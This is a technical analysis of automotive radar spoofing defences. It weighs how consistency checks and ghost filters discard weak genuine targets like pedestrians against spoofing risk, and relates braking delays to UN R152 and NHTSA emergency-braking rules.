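Trackers that wait for several detections put weak targets at a further disadvantage. Under a 3-of-4 rule, a target that the radar detects in 95% of frames has a 0.986 probability of confirmation in one window. The probability falls to 0.31 for a target detected in half the frames, and to 0.07 for the pedestrian at 100 m. The target detected in half the frames has an 85% chance of confirmation within five separate windows, but these take a second.

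A check that runs before the tracker makes this worse. If it discards 5% of the detections of the pedestrian at 50 m, the chance that the tracker fails to confirm the pedestrian in one window rises from 3.4% to 8%.

Losses also accumulate across checks. Five independent checks that each pass 99% of genuine targets together pass 0.99⁵, or about 95%. The combined loss is smaller if the same disturbance tends to make a target fail several checks at once, and it stays at 1% if every target that fails one check fails all five.

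The average pass rate can be high even when many weak targets are lost. Suppose 5% of genuine targets are weak, and each check passes 84% of the weak targets and 99.8% of the strong ones. The average pass rate is then 99% per check. After five independent checks, 99% of the strong targets remain but only 42% of the weak ones. The overall pass rate is 96%, slightly higher than the 95% expected if every target had a 99% chance of passing each check.

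### One spoofed track in a million

Nobody knows how often attackers spoof car radars, but suppose they create one track in a million. A check with a 1% false rejection rate then discards about 10,000 genuine tracks for each spoofed one, even if it catches every attack.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for a single track. If a check catches 99% of false targets and rejects 1% of genuine ones, a track that fails it has its odds of being an attack multiplied by 99. One failure raises a probability of one in a million to about one in 10,000. Three independent failures multiply the odds by about 970,000 and raise the probability to about 49%.

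A failed check is much weaker evidence that a target is false when the target is weak. If each check rejects 16% of genuine weak targets, a failure multiplies the odds that the target is false by only six. After three failures, the probability that it is false is still about one in 4,200.

The starting odds vary, however. An attacker may concentrate on one car or one stretch of road, and a radar with independent evidence of a hostile transmission should give failed checks much more weight.

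### What researchers have measured

The table lists the losses reported for several defences. The figures for the two ghost filters are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Karlsson and Kindlund report. The figures in the table are not directly comparable, because some measure lost objects and others measure classification errors.

| Defence | Genuine objects tested | Loss |
|---|---|---|
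| PRED-RAG ghost filter | Simulated moving cars and trucks, within 50 m | 6.1% |
| PRED-RAG ghost filter | Simulated objects, moving or stationary, at all distances | 4.6% |
| Ghost filter by Longman and colleagues | Simulated moving cars and trucks, within 50 m | 0.9% |
| Ghost filter by Longman and colleagues | Simulated objects, moving or stationary, at all distances | 22% |
| Network with ghost labels, Kraus and colleagues | Mostly pedestrians and cyclists | F1 score down from 95% to 91% |
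| Correlation between distant radars | Simulated aircraft | Under 5% |
| Learned track detector, Cohen and colleagues | Air and ground tracks | 2.3% to 2.8% false alarms |
| Adversarial training, two studies | People indoors and in water | 1 to 7 points of accuracy |
| Retraining by Zhu and colleagues | Cars | None |

The older ghost filter rejects more than a fifth of all genuine objects but seems to reject few if any nearby moving vehicles, so its losses must be mostly among stationary or distant objects. Karlsson and Kindlund warn that distant objects have fewer detections and less certain motion, which can mislead a velocity test. Their filter did not lose more when they included these objects. However, their simulated detections have no signal amplitude, so the experiment cannot show how losses depend on echo strength. The scenes also contained no pedestrians or cyclists.

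Among moving vehicles, a slow queue and a motorway merge caused the most errors. During the merge, a car on the far side of a guardrail kept pace with the car ahead, as a reflection of the car ahead would. Two people walking at the same speed on either side of a metal fence could cause the same error.

The work by Kraus and colleagues comes closest to measuring how many vulnerable road users a defence causes the radar to miss, but it uses an F1 score, which combines missed objects with false detections. The results for adversarial training are averages over activities such as walking, sitting and swimming. An engineer could not work out from either set of results how many more pedestrians a defended car would miss at 50 m.

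General Motors' velocity-ratio patent, the two Intel applications, Kapoor's thesis and the paper by Kweon and Monga do not report a false-rejection rate for genuine targets.

In *Design of an Automotive Radar Sensor Firmware Resilient to Cyberattacks*, Toker, Alsweiss and colleagues measure false alarms about attacks, not about targets. Their radar stays silent but keeps listening in a randomly chosen half of its chirp slots. It raises an alarm if the signal in a silent slot is more than 1.5 times the noise level, or if the signal in an active slot differs too much from the average. With the threshold at 1.5 times the noise level, they saw no false alarms in 1,000 simulated cases per setting and missed no attack at least three times as strong as the noise.

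The simulated target had an RCS of 100 m², which is 35 dB above the ITU's value for a pedestrian. The algorithm also skips target detection for the whole measurement cycle after an alarm, so a false alarm would make the radar miss every pedestrian in view. An attacker who transmits continuously could keep the radar from detecting anything, without having to imitate a target.

Silent slots make weak targets harder to detect even when nobody attacks. Sending only half the chirps lowers the SNR by 3 dB, provided the radar leaves the silent slots out of its calculation. On the example radar, the chance of detecting the pedestrian would fall from 92% to 84% at 50 m and from 28% to 10% at 100 m. The chance of detecting the car at 50 m would stay above 99%.

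The random gaps also smear a car's echo across all velocities at its distance, about 21 dB below the main peak. The echo from a pedestrian beside the car is 15 dB below that peak, so it is only 6 dB above the smear. If the detector takes its reference cells from the same distance, the pedestrian's echo is well below the 13 dB margin required for detection.

Toker and Alsweiss (2020), in *Design of a Cyberattack Resilient 77 GHz Automotive Radar Sensor*, avoid the gaps with a radar that transmits in every slot but randomly chooses whether the frequency rises or falls. An attacker's chirp with the wrong slope produces a target at a negative distance, which the radar can easily recognise. They tested the method with real 77 GHz radars and aimed for few false attack alarms, few missed attacks, and little damage from attacks too weak to detect. This design is better for weak targets because the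 radar keeps all its transmitted energy.

### Thresholds that follow the SNR

A threshold can widen as the echo weakens. If a is the part of the error that does not depend on SNR and b/√SNR is the part due to noise, the threshold

γ = 3√(a² + b²/SNR)

rejects 0.3% of genuine targets at any strength, as long as the errors are normally distributed. The same principle applies to missed frames. With three detections in 11 frames, the range-rate threshold would have to rise from 0.66 to about 1.3 m/s.

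The looser threshold also helps attackers, because a spoofer can make a false target look faint. At 1.3 m/s, about 5.5% of arbitrary Doppler velocities pass the check, compared with 2.7% at the original threshold. The check is still useful, and doubling the attacker's chance seems reasonable to avoid losing 13% of distant pedestrians.

More frames can keep the threshold narrow, but how many depends on the check. The error in a fitted range rate is inversely proportional to the number of frames to the power 1.5, so a check based on it needs about 23 frames instead of 11 to make up for errors three times as large. That takes 1.1 seconds instead of 0.5. Comparing positions between two radars relies on plain averaging, so it needs 90 frames instead of 10. That takes 4.5 seconds, which is far too long in an emergency.

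Another option is to reject a target only if it fails at least two of the five checks. If the checks are independent and each rejects 1% of genuine targets, this lowers the combined loss from 5% to 0.1%. For the weak targets that fail each check 16% of the time, the loss falls from 58% to 18%. But an attacker can then ignore the check that is hardest to pass. If that check is the comparison between two radars, the defence loses its strongest geometric limit.

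### Lower confidence instead of deletion

A system can also keep a suspicious target but lower its confidence score, which is often called soft rejection. Each check supplies a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the measured mismatch is for a genuine target and for a false one. For a faint target, the system uses a wider distribution of the errors expected from genuine targets, so a large mismatch is weaker evidence that the target is false. Later frames can restore the target's confidence score, whereas a deleted target has to start a new track.

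Karlsson and Kindlund calculate something close to such a score before they turn it into a yes-or-no label. The probability that a particular reflector and real object explain a suspected ghost is

p = p_t/(p_t + p_f),

where p_t and p_f are the densities of the velocity mismatch among correct and incorrect explanations in the simulation.

This formula treats the two possibilities as equally likely beforehand. If p is 0.9 but only one explanation in 20 is correct, the actual probability is 32%. Karlsson and Kindlund tune their decision thresholds on data in which about 40% of all objects are ghosts. They acknowledge that this could bias the filter towards classifying objects as ghosts, but think this is unlikely to matter because genuine objects are still the majority. Among nearby moving objects, however, their results imply that only 37% are genuine. For use in a car, the formula would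 need rates measured on real roads instead of equal odds.

Confidence scores help only if the driving software uses them sensibly. A planner that ignores every detection scored below 50% still discards any genuine weak targets among them, just at a later step.

### Separate rules for comfort and emergencies

Adaptive cruise control can wait for a long series of checks, since its usual response is a gentle change of speed and the driver has time to take over. Emergency braking can't wait. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² at the last moment that would still let it stop before a pedestrian. If a check delays braking by a time t, the impact speed is

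√(2avt),

where v is the initial speed and a the deceleration. A delay of 0.2 seconds, or four frames, leads to an impact at 24 km/h.

Partial braking recovers some of this loss. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² while the check runs and at 8 m/s² afterwards, the impact speed falls to 14 km/h. If the target turns out to be false, the car has slowed by less than 4 km/h. An attacker can still cause repeated small jolts, but these are far less dangerous than an emergency stop.

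### What the braking rules require

*UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) sets requirements for emergency braking in cars and vans. Once the system has detected a possible imminent collision, it must demand at least 5 m/s² of braking. For a car ahead, it must normally warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before it brakes. A radar can use those 0.8 seconds, or 16 frames, to complete a range-rate check without delaying the brakes. For pedestrians, the warning may come as late as the braking, so the radar cannot count on this extra time.

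The original regulation allowed harder impacts with pedestrians than with cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the 01 series of amendments applied the car-to-car limits to pedestrians too. The table shows the original regulation's maximum permitted impact speeds for passenger cars.

| Speed before braking | Crossing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|
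| 30 km/h | 0 km/h | 0 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 25 km/h | 0 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 35 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 45 km/h | 35 km/h |

Under the stricter limits, the 0.2-second delay at 50 km/h uses nearly the whole allowance. At 40 km/h there is no allowance, and braking one 50 ms frame after the last possible moment causes an impact at 11 km/h. These limits apply to pedestrians crossing at up to 5 km/h, on dry roads in good light.

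GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* lists a later series of amendments that added a bicycle test in September 2021. *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft from Australia's Department of Infrastructure, also covers pedestrians and bicycles. A radar maker therefore cannot expect to meet such rules with thresholds chosen from car data alone.

The UN regulation also requires systems to avoid braking when the driver would not recognise an impending collision. False reactions should not be so frequent that drivers switch the system off, which would leave pedestrians without its protection. The regulation limits this harm by requiring the system to switch itself on again each time the driver starts the car.

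Regulators have found false braking hard to test. In a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan objected that the false-reaction scenarios came from a rule for heavy vehicles on highways, and that nobody had verified them for light vehicles in cities. A 2021 supplement revised the assessment.

The US rule is more demanding. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires all new light vehicles to have emergency braking for vehicles and pedestrians, and its tests include a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstruction. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for pedestrians at speeds up to 45 mph (about 72 km/h).

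Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply with NHTSA's automatic emergency braking requirements. In November 2026, the agency proposed moving that date to September 2031, but *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026) notes that the existing deadline remains until the change is final. *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (CollisionWeek, 2026) reports that systems struggled at high speeds and in low light in NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models. Low light doesn't affect radar, so a car that fails to brake in the dark could benefit from radar detections that a strict physical consistency check might discard.

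Carmakers worry more about the opposite error, unexpected braking. Their trade group expects unpredictable and erratic driving unless the standard changes, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. NHTSA has asked for evidence, and SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* suggests the agency might reconsider if unexpected braking proves a significant risk.

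False braking already happens without attackers. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, describes an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in their lane. Truckers have also blamed false braking on overpass shadows and on guardrails in curves. Spoofing checks would not prevent most of these events, since a guardrail is a real object with consistent range and velocity.

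### When to brake for a doubtful pedestrian

An engineer can compare the two errors by assigning each a cost. If a missed pedestrian costs C_m and a false emergency stop costs C_f, the car should brake when the probability that the pedestrian is real exceeds

C_f/(C_f + C_m).

If one missed pedestrian is as bad as 1,000 false stops, the car should brake whenever the chance that a detected pedestrian is real exceeds 0.1%. Suppose one track in a million is spoofed and each failed check multiplies the odds of spoofing by 99. A pedestrian detection that fails four independent checks then still has a 1% chance of being real, so the car should brake, and it would be justified in ignoring the detection only after a fifth failure.

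Fewer failed checks are needed to reject a track if the radar has separate evidence of an attack, such as a signal in a silent chirp slot. If that evidence raises the expected share of spoofed tracks to one in ten, two independent failures are enough. It is therefore more useful to adjust the odds that a track is spoofed after such a warning than to discard the whole measurement cycle, which is what the firmware by Toker and colleagues does.

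All these probabilities are assumptions, and they cover only spoofing. Multipath ghosts are far more common than one track in a million, so a ghost filter can reasonably withhold the brakes on weaker evidence that a track is false. A camera can also resolve many doubtful cases, though it is least reliable at night.

An attacker who knows that the car accepts faint targets on weaker evidence will imitate a pedestrian instead of another car. Imitating a pedestrian takes 15 dB less power, and the checks apply wider thresholds to the false target. Partial braking limits the damage until further measurements show that the target is false, but a spoofer that keeps passing the remaining checks can still stop the car.
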